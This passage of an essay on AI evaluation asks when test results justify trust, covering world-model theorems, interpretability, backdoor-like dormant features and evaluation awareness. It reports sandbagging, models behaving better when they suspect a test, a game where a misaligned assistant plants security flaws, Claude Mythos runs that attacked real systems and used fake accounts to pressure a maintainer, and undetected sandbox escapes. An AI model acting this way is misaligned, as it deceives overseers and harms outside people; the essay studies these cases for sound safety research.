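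Earlier research on Othello had seemed to show the opposite. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reports that researchers found a representation of the board inside a network that had learned to predict legal moves. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even if it was unlike any in the training games. The two findings are compatible, since a network can use information about the board to choose a move without relying on that information when it learns something new. But they show that the question of whether a network has learned the rules of the game is too vague to have one answer.

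The probe can only test for a rule that researchers specify in advance. A poor result shows that the network doesn't favour that rule, but it doesn't show what the network favours instead.

### Newton's law with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so those of neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those of bins far apart. The network had to learn from examples which positions were close together, and it did this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that, inside the trained network, a circular orbit had become four blurred clouds of points. Representing distances this inaccurately would make the law of gravity very hard to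 learn, because the force depends on distance.

They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors build up as a network made forecasts from its own earlier forecasts, and its predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the networks to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, they predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins.

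These networks still didn't follow Newton. Liu and colleagues then limited how many earlier positions a network could use. In Newton's theory two are enough. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position now, **r**ₜ₋₁ its position one short time step Δt ago and M the sun's mass, its next position is approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − (GM/|**r**ₜ|³) **r**ₜ Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse by geometry alone, so a network given only two has to compute something like the sun's pull.

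To find out what the networks computed, the researchers used linear probes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activity inside a network and measures how closely it can match some quantity, such as the force. The R² values were roughly:

| Earlier positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a short memory represented forces almost perfectly, and the one with a long memory represented ellipses almost perfectly. The long-memory network also made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between them by test score would therefore have picked the network that represented Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's forces.

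The exchange shows that transformers can form a representation of Newtonian force, and that whether they do depends on choices that have little to do with physics. It also strengthens the original point about testing, which is that accurate forecasts don't show that a network has found the law behind the data. Both papers reach this conclusion, and Liu and colleagues report two accurate networks that represent different things.

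Liu and colleagues' result doesn't show whether the network with the short memory would pass the test that the original network failed. They didn't fine-tune it to predict forces, and a linear probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. Their task was also simpler, because the sun had the same mass in every simulation. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and a network could represent it without having learned anything about mass. They speculate that a network that had learned Newton's law would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

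Kepler's laws would work well for any small planet orbiting a single star, so they aren't just contrived to fit the planets already observed. But they would fail if a second star passed close by. In Woodward's terms, they are invariant over a narrower range of conditions than Newton's laws. Whether that matters for trust depends on whether a second star is likely to pass close by.

### When success does require a model of the world

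Some kinds of success show that a system has learned how its environment works. Richens and Everitt proved one such result for agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible.

Suppose an agent at a clinic has to decide, without examining anyone, whether to treat all the patients or none. It scores 1 for each patient it handles correctly and 0 for each mistake. 80% of the patients are ill, so the best decision is to treat everyone. An observer who sees this learns only that the agent acts as if more than half the patients are ill, since it would make the same decision if 60% or 99% were.

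Suppose someone tells the agent that a randomly chosen fraction *q* of the patients received a complete cure on the way in. The proportion still ill is 0.8(1 − *q*), and the agent should stop treating when this drops below one half, which happens when *q* exceeds 0.375. If the agent always makes the best decision, the observer can find the value of *q* at which it switches and calculate the exact original proportion of ill patients, 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8, whether or not that number appears anywhere inside the agent.

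Other changes test whether the agent has cause and effect the right way round. Suppose the ill patients usually have a fever, and someone tells the agent that every patient has taken a drug that removes fever. If the disease causes the fever, the patients are as ill as before, but if the fever causes the disease, many of them may recover. The clinic's ordinary records could look the same in both cases. An agent that keeps making the right decisions after enough such changes must have the direction of cause and effect right.

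Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, anyone who knew an agent's best decisions under every such change could reconstruct the complete network of causes behind its payoff, with all the probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small amounts of regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent has low regret after every local intervention, which is a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the others, and after every random mixture of such changes
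- these interventions can apply to any variable in the environment, including ones that the agent can't observe
- the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as a diagnosis doesn't change whether the patient is ill
- at least some changes to the environment alter the best decision.

A held-out test falls far short of the first two conditions because it includes no interventions. Even tests at several new hospitals would cover only a few of the possible changes. In the clinic, an agent that followed the rule "always treat" would have a perfect record until the cures began, without knowing anything about the disease.

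The theorem also assumes what a tester needs to establish, which is that the agent performs well under a huge range of conditions. Anyone who could establish that would already have good reason to trust the agent. The theorem mainly helps explain such wide success, by showing that it can't come from a collection of lucky shortcuts. One implication for testers is that an agent that hasn't learned approximately how its environment works must do badly after some change, but the theorem doesn't identify the change or give its probability.

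### Many goals in one environment

A second theorem concerns an agent that faces many goals in a fixed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and eventually reach. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

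Suppose pressing a button turns on a light with some unknown probability. Before a series of 100 presses, an observer asks an agent to commit to one of two goals, having the light come on at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 30 and "at most *k*" when it is well above. The observer can raise *k* until the choice changes and infer a probability of about 0.3.

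Let *n* be the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and let its chance of success on each be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate taken from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, goals of 101 steps guarantee an estimate within 0.075 of the true probability, and goals of 10,001 steps guarantee one within 0.0075. With goals of two steps, the bound is 0.75, which is useless. Richens and colleagues prove that if the goals concern only the immediate result of the next action, no method can extract any information about the probabilities, even from a perfect agent. Success on short tasks is therefore much weaker evidence of a world model than success on long ones, however many short tasks the agent completes.

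The bound is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, an agent that handles 101-step goals as well as before might act as if the probability were zero, or more than five times too high. So an agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned that a rare accident is possible.

The theorem's conditions are strict, since the agent has to do reasonably well on every goal in the set, but the method can work even when they aren't met. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the extracted model. The model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

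The proof shows that an observer could extract a world model from an agent's choices, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. In both theorems, the observer can also tell the agent which goal or change it faces. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, remove part of this help by not telling the agent which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in situations that look the same, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must keep something in memory that distinguishes them. An X-ray classifier that processes one image at a time has no such memory, so if identical images called for different labels at two hospitals, it would have to fail at one of them.

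### Looking inside

Since behaviour on a limited set of tests leaves so much open, it is natural to examine the network itself. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, give a simple proof that this can reveal something that no score on the tested distribution can. Take a reliable model that gives each input *x* a score s(x), and build a second model with the score

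s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x)

where *v* is a feature that is zero on every input the test distribution can produce. It might be a sensor that is silent in normal conditions, or a secret trigger that an attacker planted. Like Hooke's law and the ruler rule, the two models agree throughout the test, so no statistic of their outputs can tell them apart. In use, *v* may become 1 for some inputs, and a large W then reverses the second model's answers. Someone who reads the weights will find W immediately.

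Shakhovska and colleagues stress that this proves only that such pairs of models can exist, not that real models often contain a dormant feature. Finding W is easy here because the example has one number for one feature. In a large network, the equivalent of W may be spread over millions of weights, none of which looks suspicious. A customer who can use a model only through a company's website can't inspect its weights.

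The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the working parts of a network and show how they jointly produce its behaviour. Because testing can't cover every input, Kästner and Crook think researchers must understand these parts to anticipate how a system will respond to untested inputs.

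One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would identify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this. But researchers who examined the network found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. Anyone could have found the problem by putting the wrong label on an object, but they would first have needed a reason to try it.

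Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues found units in its early layers that seemed to detect curves. These units might instead have been detecting particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that they responded whatever the colour or filling. They then traced the connections back to the input and found that the network builds curves out of short lines. One of them built the same mechanism into a new network by setting its weights by hand, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. The mechanism can be described in a few sentences, although it involves about 50,000 of the original network's weights.

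This is much better evidence than a test score that these units detect curves. The researchers tried a rival explanation and ruled it out, and a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have produced a working copy. But recognising curves is a small part of recognising objects, and the work took much skilled labour. Kästner and Crook accept that the approach takes a lot of resources and won't predict everything a system does in society, but argue that some uses are dangerous enough to justify the effort and that findings about one network may apply to others.

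### Right for the same reason

Even if a full explanation of a network is out of reach, a partial one could help determine whether the network handles a new input for the same reason as the old ones. Suppose researchers find that a classifier's labels on the test images depend on cloudy patches in the lungs. When a new image arrives, they can hold every part of the network that isn't involved in detecting patches at its average value across the test images. If the label stays the same, the old explanation covers the new image. If the label changes, something else contributed to it, and a doctor should check the image.

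This could work even for parts that nobody understands. For example, a language model might contain a part that computes whether a lie would go undetected, and the answer might be "no" on every test input. Fixing that part at "no" would not change the model's behaviour during the tests. The first time the answer is "yes", the model would lie and the copy with the fixed part wouldn't, so comparing the two would raise an alarm.

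Many harmless differences, such as the image noise of a new scanner, could also change how the network reaches its answer and cause false alarms. The network can also reach a wrong answer in the usual way. If a new lung infection leaves the same cloudy patches as COVID-19, the classifier will label it "COVID-19" for the same reason it labelled earlier cases correctly. No inspection of the network would reveal that the link between the patches and COVID-19 has changed, because that link is a fact about patients.

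### Explanations have a tested range too

Researchers also have to check their explanations on some set of inputs, and an explanation that holds for those may fail for others. Researchers often infer what a unit in a network does from the inputs that activate it most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports earlier work in which this method gave conflicting accounts of the same units in a language model, depending on the collection of text used. Each account could have convinced someone who had only one collection.

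*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) simplified small transformers one component at a time to make them easier to understand, for example by keeping only the main patterns in a component's activity, and compared the simplified networks with the originals. On familiar kinds of input the two agreed closely, so the simplified version seemed to be a good account of how the original worked, but they agreed less well on several kinds of new input.

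Suppose, for example, that a network's output is 3*a* + 5*b*, where *a* and *b* are two patterns of activity. On familiar inputs, *a* typically varies by 1 and *b* by only 0.01. Dropping *b* changes the output by about 0.05, compared with the variation of 3 that comes from *a*, so a researcher could reasonably leave *b* out of a simplified account of the network. Like the dormant feature *v*, *b* matters only on inputs nobody has tested. If it rises to 1 on one of these, the simplified account is wrong by 5.

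The networks in that study were small and did a limited range of tasks, so the gap may be a different size in large language models. The researchers suspected that simplifying many components at once, as most explanations of large networks do, could widen the gap.

Experiments that switch off part of a network to see what that part does have the same weakness. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 networks to recognise correctly matched brackets. A network could check that the brackets pair up, with each opening bracket before its closing one, or it could merely check that there are equal numbers of each. The two rules disagree about the string "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't matched. The researchers examined how the networks processed familiar strings and used this to predict which rule each would follow on unfamiliar ones. They found that switching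 off a component had effects on familiar strings that were only weakly related to its effects on unfamiliar ones. Some networks also contain backup components that become active only when another part stops working, so switching off an important part may seem to do nothing.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that an explanation deserves more trust if several different methods produce it and each method gives consistent results in closely related cases. But they point out that there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with, and that the methods may all agree and still be wrong.

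A sound explanation of one network may not apply to another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied language models of four sizes, each trained with nine random seeds. He looked for a very simple mechanism: components that attend to the previous word or word fragment. These components appeared at about the same stage of training in almost every case, but their location in the network varied much more. A researcher could therefore expect a new model of this type to contain them, but would have to locate them again.

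So inspection doesn't remove the problem of drawing conclusions beyond the tested range, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for the field. Only a mathematical proof about the network could cover every input in a stated range without testing each one. But researchers can derive predictions from an explanation that they can't derive from a test score, and some of these could easily turn out to be false. For example, if certain units detect curves, they should respond to curves of any colour, including untested ones. If a series of such predictions comes true on inputs chosen to break the explanation, we have some reason to rely on it slightly beyond the tested range. An explanation that researchers have checked only on the original test images gives the fourth hospital hardly more reason for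 trust than the test score did.

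## When a system behaves differently because it is being tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine in a cleaner mode during them. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars polluted more on the road, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed this.

This differs from an ordinary distribution shift. A new scanner changes the X-rays whether or not anyone is checking the labels, so the fourth hospital can extend the tested range to its own conditions by running a test there. The Volkswagen software responded to whether conditions were inside the tested range. If a system behaves well whenever there are signs of a test, a tester who moves to new conditions may bring those signs along and see good behaviour there too. Such a system is "saferous", with the signs of a test as the condition E.

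A system can come to behave differently under testing without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues, who use Volkswagen as a precedent, also describe an experiment with digital organisms that evolved in a computer. The researchers wanted to keep replication rates low, so they checked the rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every other episode. They had no understanding of tests, but the checks favoured any organism that happened to replicate slowly while they were taking place.

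### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem formally. An evaluation regime E is a finite test protocol. A hypothesis θ specifies how a system would act in every possible exchange, including those outside the test. It does this with a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that the system takes action *a* after the exchange *h* when it also has the information *z*. The evaluation signal Z(E) is any such information that is correlated with the test, such as a standard phrase in the instructions.

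Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that it is being tested. Many other writers use the term for recognising a test, whether or not that changes what the system does. By his definition, even an X-ray classifier could be evaluation-aware. If staff crop the test images neatly and the classifier works better on cropped images, its accuracy depends on such a signal. He calls this fragility and contrasts it with strategic dependence, in which a system uses the signal to pursue different objectives in different settings. A tester who sees only the test results can't tell whether either is present, or which one.

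Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give the same probability to every possible set of test results D:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

All the hypotheses that are equivalent to the true one make up its indistinguishability set. The theorem is that no behavioural test under E can single out the true hypothesis from this set, and that the set has other members if:

- the tester observes the system only in a finite set of exchanges
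- the hypotheses include some on which behaviour depends on the signal
- at least two hypotheses, one of them true, agree throughout the tested exchanges and differ elsewhere.

The probability of any test record depends only on the tester's inputs, the signals and how likely the system is to take each possible action. If two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the system's actions throughout the test, they also assign the same probability to every record.

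The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption, so it is close to the riddle about green and grue. The signal adds a specific, plausible rival rule and a reason why more data from the same regime won't expose it. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 9 times and the second 8 times. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

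Tests still find failures and put limits on behaviour within the regime tested, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that they are useless. His theorem shows that a system could still be dangerous after a perfect test result, but doesn't give the probability of this.

He also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let R be the regime, either test or use, with equal probability. Let I(Z; R) be the mutual information between R and everything the system can observe, which measures how much those observations reveal about the regime. Then

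V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

where V is the largest difference, for any kind of behaviour, between its probability in tests and its probability in use. If the observations reveal nothing, V is zero. If they allow a guess that is right 60% of the time in both regimes, the information is 0.020 (in natural units), and no behaviour can be more than about 20 percentage points commoner in use than in tests. If the guess is right 95% of the time, the limit is 99 points, which is hardly a limit at all.

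This is a good argument for making tests hard to recognise. But testers can't easily calculate the limit for a real system, because it may respond to signs they haven't noticed.

### What a clean result is worth if the system recognises tests

Kovařík and colleagues give a coding example in which a misaligned assistant misbehaves on 1% of inputs. If the odds of misalignment start out even, 1,000 tests with no misbehaviour reduce them to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, which is below 1 in 20,000.

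Now suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that a misaligned assistant recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well on those. Only about 50 tests could then catch it, and the odds fall only to 0.99⁵⁰ to 1, or about 0.6 to 1. The probability of misalignment has gone from 50% to 38%. Other rates of recognition give the following results:

| Share of tests recognised | Odds of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests |
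|---|---|
| None | 1 to 23,000 |
| 50% | 1 to 150 |
| 90% | 1 to 2.7 |
| 95% | 1 to 1.7 |
| All | 1 to 1 |

The 1,000 clean results look the same in every row, so testers need other evidence to tell which row applies. If the assistant recognises 95% of tests, 20,000 tests would bring the odds back below 1 in 20,000, but only if it also failed to recognise 5% of the new ones. Adding tests that it always recognises would not lower the odds.

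Kovařík and colleagues also treat testing as a game. A misaligned assistant faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. It chooses how often to misbehave and values only misbehaviour on the real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, its best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 inputs. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it puts security flaws into about 10 of the 10,000 real tasks. Tests that the assistant can't recognise therefore usually catch it, and they limit how often it misbehaves if it passes. An assistant that recognises every test can pass them all and then misbehave on all 10,000 real tasks.

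The assistant may be able to tell tests from real use only some of the time. If signs of testing appear in only some tests, it may misbehave in the others, where testers can catch it. But if the only revealing signs occur in real use, it may behave well until it sees one, and no number of tests without those signs will expose the misbehaviour. Testers therefore need to look for features of real use that their tests lack, as well as features that reveal a test.

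### Do current models behave differently in tests?

Language models have been able to distinguish many tests from real use for some time. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and the probes correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. But a probe can find information that a model never uses, as with the networks that predicted orbits.

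Newer models often write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute examines leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, just as a driver who suspects there is a speed camera ahead may have been keeping to the limit anyway. How often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use also matters. If it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks too, the suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real tasks.

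Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7 was answering biology questions after being given documents stating that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging, but then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and gave the right answers. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting a test, though this is only one case, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted.

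Experiments that change whether a model suspects it is being tested are better evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model did more covert harm when researchers removed its awareness of a test, and less when they added it. This is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, provided that the change affected behaviour only through the model's awareness of the test. If so, scores on such tests make the model look safer than it would be when it doesn't suspect a test.

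When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

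cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair. A model that decides to remark that a scenario looks artificial has made a concrete choice because of the test, but so has one that decides not to commit a crime. What a customer needs to know is how far the model shows evaluation invariance, which cheema defines as behaving consistently whether or not it believes that it is in a test. Anthropic's own guidelines for Claude ask for this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the evaluation group METR later reviewed, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

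### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security exercises. Anthropic explained in July that, in the first three cases it disclosed, the model had to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact left the models connected to the internet, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

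Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no further case of similar or worse severity. This suggests that such cases are rare, but most of the transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached a real system.

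The models had some excuse because their instructions were false, but that excuse is weaker in a separate incident at AISI in July 2026, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found that this caused no real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that the code-sharing site was probably "genuinely real", but the model still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

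AISI researchers then reran the exercise in simulated copies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

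So a model's stated belief that everything was simulated may not explain why it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that attacks whenever it can reason its way to the conclusion that nobody will get hurt is safe only while that conclusion is correct. It was correct in the copies, where the targets really were simulated, however bad the model's reasons, but the July incident shows that such conclusions are sometimes wrong.

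Signs of a test can therefore make a model more careful or less careful, so testers can't correct for them by marking down every good score. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have known they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict good results, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. Changing only how strongly the models suspect a test might settle it.

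### More realistic tests

An obvious remedy is to remove the signs that the system is being tested. AISI used Petri, Anthropic's publicly released set of testing tools, to build a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often in this environment than with Petri alone.

AISI also checked which features of its tests let a model recognise them. It summarised anonymous tasks from its staff's actual use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ran them in the test environment. If a model can still tell these runs from real use, the cause is more likely to be the environment than the task. Testers could then improve details such as the files and the replies from tools. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns that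 inconsistencies in such details can reveal a test.

A model may write down fewer suspicions that it is being tested without improving as much as the drop suggests. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a Mythos model that responded to a test without showing this in its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers therefore need access to models' internals.

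Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave models internet access in its July tests so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest security tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. These precautions seem clearly justified, but each one makes the test differ from the outside world in a way that a model might notice.

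Developers could instead make real use look more like a test. Kovařík and colleagues mention limiting the inputs in use to match those in testing, and their calculation suggests that a strategic system would restrain itself if it could never rule out a test. The incidents of 2026 are a reason for caution, because a model that takes less care when it believes nothing is real would become more dangerous if real tasks looked like exercises. Before choosing this approach, a developer would need to know whether that belief makes the model more or less careful, which cheema asks Anthropic to measure.

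AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups. The experts disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence at all.

### Evidence from ordinary use

Records of real use avoid the problem of an artificial setting, but somebody has to notice the failures in them. Suppose reviewers examine *n* real uses and find no failure, and would have noticed a fraction *c* of any that occurred. The rule of three then becomes

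p ≤ 3/(cn)

If reviewers notice half of all failures across a million uses, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below six in a million. This assumes that they know *c*, the share of failures they notice, and that the system fails no more often in the uses they don't examine.

Both assumptions are weaker for the newest models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, mentions that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. It also describes a test in which AISI told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

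That result suggests that a detection rate measured on last year's models may be too high for this year's. It doesn't give a value of *c* for a product in use, because the monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, AISI had the model's safeguards switched off, and the figure leaves out the many runs in which the model refused.

Developers can start collecting records of how a model behaves in real use before they release it. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI, besides running fixed tests, monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them. The staff give the model real tasks, so a model that correctly judges whether it is being tested has no reason to behave as it would in a test. But the records cover only what the staff ask for. A year of reliable help with programming is good evidence about next month's programming, but it includes few of the rare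 situations in which a strategic system would gain most by misbehaving.

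## Trust limited to stated operating conditions

A company that lets an AI system help with programming but not with payments limits its trust to the kind of work on which the system has a track record. It can do this without knowing how the system works. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, can be used to defend this practice. Under this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. By this standard, people were justified in trusting their eyes for thousands of years before anyone understood the retina.

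If a doctor believes every label the X-ray classifier produces, the share of those beliefs that are true equals the classifier's accuracy at her hospital. A reliabilist would say that a shortcut matters only if it lowers that accuracy. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory to computer models and called the result computational reliabilism. Grote and colleagues list the four safeguards it relies on: formal checks and benchmark tests, trials under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts. None of these requires an explanation of how the model reaches its answers. But they object that a history of use and expert approval provide much support only where a profession already has settled standards for using such a model, and AI often disrupts those standards. For example, people disagree about how much a judge should rely on a program's estimate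 of the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

### Reliable over which cases?

A process is reliable only over some class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose a 17-year-old girl who is 1.7 metres tall has an X-ray at one of the three original hospitals, and the classifier's test results include these:

| Class | Test images | Labelled correctly |
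|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5,000 | 95% |
| Patients under 18 | 50 | 0% |
| Patients taller than 1.5 metres | 4,800 | 96% |

She belongs to all three classes, so the table doesn't settle whether her doctor should believe the label. Hans Reichenbach, who faced the same problem in the theory of probability, advised using the narrowest class with enough data. His advice rules out the first row but doesn't decide between the other two, and the test included no tall patients under 18.

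Knowing why the classifier failed on the fifty children would help decide which group the girl belongs in. If it failed because their chests are small, she belongs with the tall patients, but if it failed because their bones are still growing, she may belong with the children. Grote and colleagues describe Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process need only be reliable over a local range of similar cases, as long as the range is large enough that its success in this case is no accident. That still requires a measure of similarity, which for the girl could be age or height.

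Writing down a tested range means choosing one of these classes. A manager deciding whether to buy the classifier may need only the first row, because the average matters to the hospital as a whole. A doctor deciding about one patient needs a class whose boundary can be explained, as an engineer can explain where a spring stops obeying Hooke's law. Reliabilists seem right that trust doesn't require a full explanation of the system, but choosing the class often requires some knowledge of what causes the system's errors.

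### Right by luck

A stopped clock shows 8:14, and someone who looks at it at 8:14 forms a true belief about the time. Clocks are generally reliable, so the belief is also justified, but most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that accuracy alone doesn't put them in that position. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that answers "healthy" regardless of the patient's condition is right 98% of the time.

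He proposes adding what philosophers call the safety condition. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been false, meaning it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person would still hold it. The belief based on the stopped clock fails this condition, because a minute later the clock would have shown the same time and been wrong. A classifier that recognises gulls by the water behind them fails too, because it would also call a warbler in front of water a gull.

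This condition is weaker than a ban on irrelevant features. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 as well. It computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When both numbers are 1, a tool for explaining the model's answers would reasonably report that *y* contributed. But *z* is 0 whenever *x* is 0, and 1 or 1.3 whenever *x* is 1, so the model is always right and its answers are safe.

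Safety can also depend on where people use a model. Vandenburgh imagines a classifier that recognises COVID-19 but mistakes SARS for it. If it labels every patient with either disease "COVID-19", about 99% of those labels are right at a hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients and one SARS patient. At a hospital with 100 of each, only half are right, and even a correct label there is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS.

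Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby when its probability, given the model's output, exceeds some threshold. On that reading, his disagreement with reliabilism is smaller than it seems, since a reliabilist could choose the class "patients at this hospital whom the classifier labels COVID-19" and reach the same verdict in both hospitals. The two views still differ about rare mismatches. Warblers in front of water may be too rare to meet the threshold, yet Vandenburgh considers a model unsafe if it would misidentify them, even if nobody ever shows it one. He needs a way to measure nearness that doesn't depend only on probability, and he acknowledges that nobody has worked one out for machine learning.

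Whether trust requires knowledge depends on what the user does with the output. Vandenburgh takes trust to mean accepting the output without further inquiry, and a doctor should probably meet the standard of knowledge before using a single label to send a patient home with no follow-up. But people often act sensibly with less than knowledge. A hospital could use the same label to decide who gets a second test first, and it would need only a good estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the hospital's patients.

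### Instruments and experts

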